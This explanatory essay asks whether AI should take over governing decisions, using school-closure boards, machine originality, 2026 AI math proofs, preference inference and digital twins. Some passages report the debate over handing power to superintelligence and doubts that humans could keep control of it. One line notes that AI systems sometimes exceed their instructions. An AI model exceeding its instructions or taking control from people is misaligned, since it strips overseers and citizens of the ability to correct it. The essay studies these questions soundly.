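# Whether AI can take over governing decisions, and where human judgement about what people want is still needed

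## What a governing decision involves, and the two positions

A governing decision is a choice by a government, or by those who direct a company, that binds other people, such as setting a tax or shutting a factory. Machines already have a part in many such decisions, and rule in which algorithms make or shape them is called algocracy. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, describe American health insurers that use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment, and judges who ask chatbots what a statute's words mean. They expect more of this but do not expect AI to govern outright any time soon.

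People disagree about how far AI should take over governing decisions, and in November 2026 the heads of the AI companies argued about it publicly. The news site Axios had reported a view, supposedly common inside Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that turning governance over to AI was "a terrible idea", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

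### The steps, in the case of a school

Suppose a city is losing pupils and has to decide whether to close a school. Someone must learn what people want, settle conflicts between those wants, forecast the effects of each option, choose one, authorise the choice, carry it out, and correct it if it goes wrong. In practice these steps overlap and officials go back and forth between them, but it helps to separate them because a machine that is good at one may be no use for another. American school boards went through the whole sequence many times in 2025 and 2026 as enrolment fell, and their meetings show what each step requires.

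Wants are what people prefer, whether or not they have said so or acted on it (economists call them "preferences"). The Adams 12 district in Colorado spent five weeks and more than 30 hours trying to learn what people wanted through listening sessions, school meetings and public hearings, according to CBS News' *Adams 12 is latest Colorado school board voting to close schools*. Such hearings reach mainly the people who attend, but they can change the result. CBS News' *Broward school board votes to close six campuses after daylong meeting* reports that Bair Middle School in Broward County, Florida, was on the closure list until pupils and residents spoke in its favour and the board voted against closing it. In Denver7's *Boulder Valley board votes to close 4 schools, consolidate others*, the superintendent of that Colorado district said the money from closures would go where the community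 had asked for it the previous spring, while a mother was certain that nobody had listened. They may both have been right, because a parent can want more money spent on pupils without wanting her own child's school closed to provide it.

That is already a conflict between wants, and more information does not always resolve it. The Poudre district in northern Colorado voted to close four schools but spared three in the mountains, whose families had warned that longer bus rides would put public education out of easy reach, according to CBS News' *Northern Colorado school district board votes to close 4 schools, merge others*. Facts alone do not settle how much money a shorter bus ride is worth. That takes a value judgement, a decision about how much one good matters against another. Sometimes a government makes the judgement in advance and writes it down, as in England's statutory guidance,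 *Closing maintained schools* (2026), which contains a presumption against closing rural schools. Sometimes a group uses an aggregation rule, a procedure such as majority voting that turns many people's wants into one collective choice.

Forecasting looks more like a job for a machine, and the boards' forecasts could be more accurate. Adams 12 had projected a fall of about 658 pupils over a single school year, but the later count pointed to slightly more than 1,200. Boulder Valley expected to lose another 1,700 pupils by 2030, at a cost of about $26 million over five years. Families also respond to the decision itself, which is harder to forecast than the number of children. When reporters asked the Boulder Valley superintendent whether closures would drive more families away, he said the district's record made him confident they would stay. In Adams 12, a mother who had fought the plan said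 she did not imagine going back.

Choosing combines forecasts with value judgements. The Boulder Valley superintendent said that the choice of schools came down to where pupils live, where the schools stand and what enrolment would be in five years. These can all be measured or forecast, but somebody had to choose them over other considerations, such as the special education that one mother feared her sons would lose. People who share a goal can also disagree about how to meet it. In Olathe, near Kansas City, a parent quoted in KCUR's *Olathe Public Schools board approves closure of 6 schools* (2026) accepted that the district had to close schools but said that it had chosen the wrong ones, without a proper evaluation.

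A good choice binds nobody until someone with the right to adopt it does so. Boston 25 News' *Boston School Committee votes to close 3 schools despite heated opposition* reports that the city's mayor and school superintendent said the district recommends and the School Committee must decide, and that the committee approved the closures 6 to 1 after three hours of public comment. The district's planners lack the committee's legitimacy, the property that gives a ruler or procedure the right to make binding decisions, as distinct from making good ones. Even officeholders can disagree about legitimacy. When the Buffalo board voted 5 to 4 to close six schools, a member who voted no protested that the community had elected the board and the board was now ignoring the community, according to WKBW's *'Total disgrace': Buffalo school board approves plan to close six schools*.

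Carrying out the decision takes longer than making it. Boston allowed about 18 months for this. Adams 12 has to move nearly 1,600 pupils and find work for 341 staff. The one board member who voted against its plan did so partly because she wanted guarantees about class sizes in the receiving schools.

Decisions can be corrected in several ways. A Buffalo teacher said his school would appeal to the state's education commissioner and then, if necessary, to a court. He also promised to remind the members who had voted for closure of their vote for as long as they sat on the board, which he could do because he knew who they were. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. A board can also plan to correct itself. South Bay Union in California closed one school, kept two others open for the time being and arranged to review the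 numbers every quarter because, as a board member says in KGTV's *South Bay Union School District board votes to close at least one*, the plan rested on projections. The English guidance has sections on referring a decision to an outside adjudicator, modifying it and revoking it.

### Two positions

Many people hold that a machine only processes what people give it, so people must decide. The strongest version of this argument is about goals. A program can find the closures that save the most money or the ones that add least to bus journeys, but someone has to choose which to look for, and on this view that choice is the real decision. Schneier and Sanders give the example of the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, which began a scheme that pays vendors for using AI to reject "wasteful" requests for treatment quickly. They point out that the same technology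 could just as easily be used to approve necessary treatment sooner. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, claim more generally that there is no established science for choosing which goal a society should optimise. They add that systems built on data favour what people can measure over things like friendship and trust.

One argument for this position, that AI "only processes what it is given", will persuade fewer people if machines come to propose goals and give good reasons for them. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this has begun to happen. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published in Hyperdimensional in which he speaks for himself and not for the company, he calls the "mere tool" argument a form of complacency. He argues for human rule on the ground that citizens do not lose their right to a say because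 a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. People's lives also go well or badly as a result of what they decide. Amodei notes that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since antiquity, and argues that even if they were right, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

The opposing position is that a sufficiently able system, built to serve human wants, could decide better than politicians or directors. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* distinguishes this position from the belief that AI should replace humanity or override its interests, which the essay condemns. It argues that if a state exists to help individuals reach their own goals, it is a provider of services such as public order and redistribution, and people generally let machines provide a service once the machines do it better.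 The essay imagines an election in which one candidate is a future Claude that is "perfectly-aligned" (its aims are the ones people meant it to have), cleverer than its rivals, unable to lie and closer to the voter's own opinions than any of them. On this argument, the voter would seem to have no reason to choose anyone else.

Supporters of handover can also point to the failings of the people now in charge. An opinion piece in Lidovky.cz, *Politici a soudci, na záda vám dýchá umělá inteligence* (roughly, "politicians and judges, AI is breathing down your necks"), observes that a politician wants re-election and applause, whereas an AI's mistakes would at least not come from vanity. The piece still predicts that people will remain irreplaceable for a long time, because politics is a clash of values as well as a search for the best solution. Companies face commercial pressure to hand over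 decisions. Ball describes a firm whose AI systems negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than human competitors can, so that its managers and owners only slow it down and have every incentive to give up control. He means this as a warning, though someone who cares mainly about results could take it as a recommendation.

A more modest proposal in the Astral Codex Ten essay leaves citizens more control. Each person would train an AI representative on their political opinions. It would negotiate with other people's representatives and vote as that person would if better informed. This relies on extrapolated wants, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which can differ a good deal from what they say they want today. Citizens could override their representatives on any issue, so this is a revocable delegation, in which people hand over a decision but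 keep the power to take it back.

### Ability, legitimacy and trust

People making these arguments often talk past each other because they are answering different questions: whether a machine can do the work, whether it has the right to, and whether it would be safe to let it. The school case shows that the answers can differ. A program might forecast enrolment far better than Adams 12 did and still have no more right to close a school than a good accountant has. The board kept its right to decide even though the district's forecast was badly wrong.

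The claim that "machines only process what they are given" is about ability, and evidence can count for or against it. Ball and Amodei argue mainly about legitimacy, so better machines would not change their minds. The imaginary election is about legitimacy too, because it assumes a candidate as able and trustworthy as anyone could ask for. It also assumes the candidate can take office lawfully, through a constitutional amendment and a vote, so a critic has to explain why people may not choose such a ruler, or why they would be wrong to.

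In *AI開始做政治決策，人類還能治理國家嗎？* ("AI is starting to make political decisions: can humans still govern?"), an extract from the Chinese edition of their book on AI, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie suggest that people may still prove ungovernable by machines, even when the machines' decisions are beneficial and come with reasons. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that consent is needed earlier, because a legitimate process would begin by asking the public whether to build such systems at all.

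Trust depends on what a system would do with power and who could stop it. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, denies that superintelligence is coming and sees the danger in the people who control the software. An Astral Codex Ten essay also worries about people, but would respond by entrusting some power to AI. It argues that would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse, but that once AI replaces both, a handful of officials could seize power alone. Its remedy is AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, which it admits is already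 a kind of handover. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes the prospect of a handover but thinks the known alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, unless people refrain from building superintelligence.

### Advising, deciding with approval, deciding alone

"Letting AI decide" can mean three things. The machine might advise, for example by ranking the city's schools by cost and condition, and the board can use or ignore the ranking. It might decide with human approval, drawing up a closure list that takes effect once the board signs it. Or it might decide alone, and the schools close without a vote. Human oversight means that a person can review, change or stop the machine's decision, so it can exist even where the machine normally acts alone.

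Existing uses fall at different points along this range. Schneier and Sanders mention a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who uses AI for advice, asking for second opinions on the plain meaning of words. They also mention a law in Brazil that AI wrote in full and people approved in 2023. An insurer's algorithm that refuses a claim comes closest to deciding alone, though it works within rules that people set.

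Amodei distinguishes governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and says his view on automating tasks is mixed. This may explain his February 2026 remark that people really want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports the remark alongside his denial. The distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, refusing an insurance claim is a particular task, but it also binds the patient.

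### AI systems in late 2026

AI systems are now very strong in mathematics and programming. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which independent mathematicians have checked by computer. The article leaves open whether this ability extends far beyond such abstract fields. Human researchers still set the agenda and make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said after the proof that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot match a teenager who learns to drive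 in 20 hours of practice. The article notes that researchers have no common threshold for settling the disagreement.

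## Whether a machine can think for itself

Someone who says that a machine cannot think for itself may mean that it has only the ideas people gave it, that it has no aims of its own, or that it does not understand what is at stake in its actions. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a system might produce new ideas while serving someone else's aims, perhaps without understanding anything. The claims also differ in how well they support the conclusion that humans must keep deciding.

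### Ideas that nobody supplied

People doubted that a machine could have ideas of its own before electronic computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

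In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the remark did not rule out a later machine that would "think for itself", since Lovelace had only lacked evidence that would encourage her to believe in one. Turing thought that even the Analytical Engine might in a sense have had this ability, because with enough storage and speed it could have been programmed to imitate a machine that had it. To the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he answered that perhaps people never do either, since work that looks original may have grown from what someone was taught. He also reported that machines often surprised him. This is possible because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a fact they know, so a programmer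 can know every rule in a program and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

Turing then compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most minds resemble the small pile and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. He could not prove that it could, and proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does. He added that its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

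Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, defend a modern version of Lovelace's doubt. They argue that AI predicts from existing data, whereas people reason from theories about causes, and that new knowledge comes from these theories. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900 the evidence, a long record of crashes and the doubts of eminent scientists, suggested that people would not fly soon. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, had a theory of what earlier designs lacked, and built gliders and a wind tunnel to test it. A system that only extended the data of 1900 would have predicted more crashes. Felin and Holweg call this kind of gap between what someone believes and what the data support a data–belief asymmetry.

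Mathematics offers the best test so far of whether AI can go beyond what people gave it, because outsiders can establish whether a new idea is correct. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026. By his account, reported in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,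 Alpöge predicts that this one line will astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense, so he almost certainly did not supply those parts himself. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In that comparison, Alpöge set the direction, which matters for the question of aims, but Claude did most of the work.

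Outsiders have checked this proof more thoroughly than any of the year's other results. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checker applies strict logical rules and works quite differently from a statistical AI model. It is therefore unlikely to share the model's mistakes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Anthropic researchers later used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked that version and found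 no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The evidence for OpenAI's results is more mixed. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. Within a day it withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many of the results come with Lean proofs. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, says that he downloaded all of these proofs and found them internally consistent, though he does not claim to understand them. OpenAI accepts that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. The independent panel of mathematicians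 that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, but it did not publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had.

The origin of the ideas is a particular issue for work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that under these equations a flow can break down in finite time. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026) reported that rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then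 found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks that the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with nothing pushing it from outside. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

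Another OpenAI result suggests how much these systems depend on earlier human work. The company's model produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In November a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the unsolved half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

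Lovelace's remark does not fit these systems. They have produced correct steps that no person had supplied, and Turing would have pointed out that human mathematicians build on their predecessors too. Felin and Holweg's argument holds up better, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A model can try thousands of arguments, discard the faulty ones and keep those that pass a check, whereas the Wright brothers had to get new data by flying. Closing a school is more like flying, because no program like Lean can check whether families will leave the district.

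Still, a machine's shortage of original ideas is not a strong reason to keep humans in control. School boards rarely invent the closure plans they vote on. District staff draw them up, often with consultants, but nobody thinks this entitles the staff to the final vote. Since coming up with a plan does not qualify someone to decide on it, a lack of original ideas cannot be what disqualifies a machine.

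The Riemann proof did depend on people to check that it proved the statement they cared about, since Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before Claude existed. But in a city with too many schools, people disagree about what the problem is, and a system needs an aim before it can start.

### Aims of its own

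Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became worried about handing important decisions to machines after he wrote ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in a first interview. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he regarded ELIZA as the solution to a limited problem, but many people took it for a general solution to how computers could understand language. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that people can eventually program, from choosing, which comes from judgement and takes in emotions and other things that nobody can calculate. A Just Tech piece with the same title as the book summarises his conclusion that computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

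On this account, finding the closures that save the most money is deciding, and settling whether the money is worth the longer bus rides is choosing. A present-day chatbot, however, will also answer the question about bus rides and give reasons. Weizenbaum would presumably say that it has only computed an answer. But human choices have causes too, in upbringing and temperament, and his distinction gives no way to tell from the outside whether an answer was chosen or only computed. Asking whose aims the answer serves is more useful, and for a machine that governs, this question leads to a dilemma.

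If a machine has no aims of its own, whoever sets its aims governs through it. For example, a program that ranks schools for closure needs a dollar value for each minute of a child's travel, and whoever enters that value has made much of the decision. It might be the school board, or an engineer at the firm that sold the program, whom no one in the city has heard of. People who argue that humans must decide because machines cannot think have something like the school board in mind, but their argument requires only that some human decide, and the engineer would meet that requirement too.

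Arguably, nobody really sets the aims of a modern AI system. Its maker trains it on large amounts of text and then adjusts its behaviour, partly by having many people rate its answers, and the resulting tendencies may not exactly match anyone's intentions. Systems also sometimes exceed their instructions. This makes it harder to say who governs through the machine, but it doesn't help the people governed, who would be living under aims that nobody chose.

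If the machine does have aims of its own, people need a reason to be bound by them. Good aims are not reason enough. A wise and kind stranger who moves to a city cannot close its schools, even if her views on education are sound. Supporters of handing decisions to AI will give a better reason, that the machine's aims match what people want. But somebody has to establish that they match and keep checking, because people change their minds and companies update their systems. People also disagree with each other. The imaginary candidate in the Astral Codex Ten essay has the aims that people meant it to have, and a voter could reasonably ask which people those were.

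Greater ability makes a system better at reaching its aims, whoever set them. If a figure chosen by an engineer guides the machine, greater ability gives that figure more effect. If the aims are the machine's own and slightly wrong, greater ability lets it do more damage and makes it harder to stop. However able the machine is, the city's residents still have to decide whose aims should bind the city, and why.

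However, the dilemma also applies to human rulers. An official without convictions serves whoever appointed him, and one with strong convictions needs a mandate to act on them. Elections, fixed terms and courts deal with this imperfectly, and people could devise similar arrangements for machines, such as voting on a system's aims every few years. So the dilemma does not show that a person has to make each decision. A city could adopt a set of aims and leave thousands of decisions to a machine that pursued them. But the residents could not also hand over the choice of aims, because they would then need a reason to accept the aims of whoever made that choice.

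### Understanding what is at stake

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the reply given in the book, and passes it back. If the book is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

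According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole may understand Chinese even if he does not, much as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what any of the characters meant. His critics replied that such a man would be running a second mind, whose knowledge he could not reach. Talking to the room cannot settle the dispute, because Searle stipulated that its answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

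That stipulation limits how much the argument supports human control. If a room with no understanding can answer any question in perfect Chinese, another such room might produce an excellent plan for closing schools. Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument may give no reason to expect machines to make bad decisions.

Mathematicians are already in a position a little like the man's. The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said they "do not claim to fully understand" its written version. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it. Rubinstein's attempt to explain the ideas behind the Riemann proof to human readers had reached 265 pages by late November and still had gaps. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object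 that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. Someone who disagrees with them about mathematics could still think a similar standard suits government. Mathematicians can wait years for an explanation because a theorem obliges nobody to do anything, but parents whose school is about to close need the reasons while they can still dispute them.

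Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks that today's machines lack judgment and that this affects how well they decide. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he separates judgment from "reckoning", the kind of calculation AI excels at. The University of Toronto, where he taught, describes his idea of judgment as calm deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. For Smith this includes treating one's descriptions of the world as answerable to the world itself. A system that reckons can take a table of bus times and minimise the total. Someone with judgment may realise that the table leaves out a boy who cannot ride a bus, and stop relying on it. The boy is far from the meeting but still matters to it. This relation is close to what Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) calls the "middle distance",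 Smith's earlier term for the space between direct causal contact and irrelevance.

In the abstract of a University of Copenhagen talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith limits his claim to AI "as currently conceived", and he does not say that no machine could ever do this. He was also writing years before the systems of 2026. People can also test whether a system notices that its description of a problem has left out something important. They could give it closure plans with gaps of this kind and compare its performance with that of experienced officials. If it did as well as they did, Smith's distinction would give little reason to prefer the officials, even if philosophers still doubted that the machine understood anything.

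A system is conscious if being that system feels like something. A machine could conceivably pass every test of whether it can think for itself without being conscious. One argument that good decisions require consciousness is that someone who has never felt fear or grief may misjudge how much they matter. But officials routinely make decisions about experiences they have never had, such as raising a disabled child, and good officials do so by listening to people who have. A machine might learn the same way, though it might also misjudge how much those experiences matter, as officials do.

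Consciousness seems to matter more for accountability. The Buffalo teacher who promised to keep reminding board members of their vote was counting on the reminders to bother them. A machine that feels nothing can still explain a decision, but it is hard to see how it could bear the consequences. Switching it off may prevent further mistakes, but it punishes nobody. Courts fine companies, which have no feelings either, but those fines work because they hurt the owners and managers. By the same reasoning, a machine that makes decisions need not be conscious, as long as the people behind it will suffer if it decides badly.

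Something like this happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. He was criticizing Alpöge, although Claude had worked out the parts that Alpöge could not follow. It is less clear who should get the credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award it to Alpöge. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

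If a machine turned out to be conscious, it could suffer for its mistakes, and that would remove one objection to letting it decide. However, consciousness would not give it the right to decide. Everyone in a city is conscious, but only school board members can vote to close a school.

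## Finding out what people want

A machine that serves the residents of a city has to know what they want, and it can only work this out from what they do and say. Votes, surveys, purchases and conversations all provide evidence, but each has a weakness. A vote covers a candidate's whole programme, so it reveals little about any single policy. Surveys can ask about one policy at a time, but respondents give up nothing by answering, and many will give an opinion on something they have never thought about. People do give up money when they buy things, but what they buy depends on how much money they have, and they don't individually buy public services such as school bus routes. In conversation, people can explain their reasons and attach conditions, but someone then has to interpret what they said.

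### Working back from a choice

Suppose the city has closed its school and must choose between a clinic and a park for the site. An official asks a resident which she would prefer, and she picks the clinic. The standard way to draw a conclusion from her choice is to assume that people usually choose what they value but sometimes make mistakes, especially when they value the options almost equally. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. The probability that she chooses option a is

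P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU)

where the sum runs over all the options. U is how much she values an option, and β is how reliably she chooses what she values. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the option she values most.

We can compare two hypotheses about her. On the clinic hypothesis, she values the clinic at 1 and the park at 0, and on the park hypothesis the values are reversed. If β is 1, the probability that she picks the clinic is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, on the clinic hypothesis and 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, on the park hypothesis. After she picks the clinic, a machine that initially gave the hypotheses equal probability should give the clinic hypothesis a probability of 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), which is again 0.73. If she picked the clinic on four more occasions, the probability would rise above 0.99.

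These figures depend on β being 1. A resident who valued the park but had a β of −1 would tend to choose the option she wanted less. For her, exp(βU) is 1 for the clinic and about 0.37 for the park, so she picks the clinic with a probability of 1/1.37, or 0.73. A resident who values the clinic and has a β of 1 picks it exactly as often. Observing the two residents for longer would not distinguish them, because only the product of β and U affects what people choose, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged.

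Many people choose against their wants in some areas of life, though few do in all of them. If a smoker wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, someone who saw only his receipts would conclude that he wants them. With the formula, we also can't tell from people's choices how strongly they want things. If a resident valued the clinic twice as much but chose half as reliably, she would behave the same way as before. This doesn't affect how one person ranks her options, but it matters when a city has to weigh her wish for a clinic against her neighbour's wish for a park.

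Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result, that a person's behaviour alone does not determine what she wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if a machine could correctly predict what she would do in every possible situation, its predictions would fit any set of wants, because each set can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

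Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A believable account would have to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need figures for many such effects. Even if the machine found the believable account, reversing both the wants and the planner would give another about as simple. Their claim that believable accounts are more complicated than absurd ones is a conjecture, but the point about reversal follows for any reasonable measure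 of simplicity.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. People judge each other's wants every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Later researchers have tried to make as few assumptions as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person's biases stay the same across many different tasks. This rules out explanations in which she thinks differently in every situation, but not the explanation that she is trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Ruling that out takes a further assumption, such as that people are closer to rational than to perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann describe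 a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's behaviour, and they call it a promising first try.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that irrational behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than perfectly rational behaviour would, if the machine models her biases correctly. For example, a perfectly rational resident picks the clinic every time, whether she slightly prefers it or desperately needs it, whereas a noisily rational one picks it more often the more she values it. But when Chan and colleagues treated systematic biases as random mistakes, the inference could be so poor that ignoring the person's choices altogether worked better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there has been little research on how wrong a model of human choice can be before inferences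 from it fail.

A school board also has only its residents' behaviour to go on, so machines are not at a disadvantage here. A language model is also trained on a great deal of what people write about one another's mistakes, so it may well have picked up most of their assumptions. But relying on those assumptions is still a choice that can have serious effects. If the city's system treats a mother's opposition to a closure as short-sighted, it is applying a standard of rationality that she may reject. More data about her behaviour will not establish who is right, so she needs some way to dispute the standard.

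### Predicting particular people

Language models usually predict what someone would say without separating what that person wants from their mistakes. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as they would. Twins appeal to governments and companies because listening to people takes a long time, while a twin of every resident could answer any number of questions overnight. The AI representatives in the Astral Codex Ten essay would also have to be good twins before they could negotiate for anyone.

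The best-known test of twins dates from 2024. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model information about each participant and asked it to predict that person's answers, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview. In a 2026 revision they repeated the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5 and got these results:

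| How the answer was predicted | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

So demographic facts were almost useless for predicting individuals, while people's own accounts of themselves helped a good deal. A short account was nearly as good as a long one. Deleting 80% of each interview only lowered accuracy to 67.1%. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy to 75.2%.

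Reports of this work often quote a higher figure, which is a twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people match their own earlier answers. The 2024 version scored 85% on that measure. The adjustment fairly allows for people's inconsistency, but it also makes weak methods look good. Based on the figures in the table, predicting that everyone gives the most common answer would score about 75%.

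Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic facts missed people's choices by 0.27, predictions from the interviews and surveys by 0.29, and assuming that everyone behaved like the average participant by 0.28. The simulated people were too rational, staying closer than real people did to the choices that earn the most money. A twin may therefore be better at predicting what someone says about fairness than how she acts when being fair costs her money.

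Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, were less impressed with twins. They studied Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and economic preferences. In 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, they asked these people and their twins the same questions, such as whether they would share a particular article. They measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about the person 0.734, a model with only demographic facts 0.746, and the full twins 0.748.

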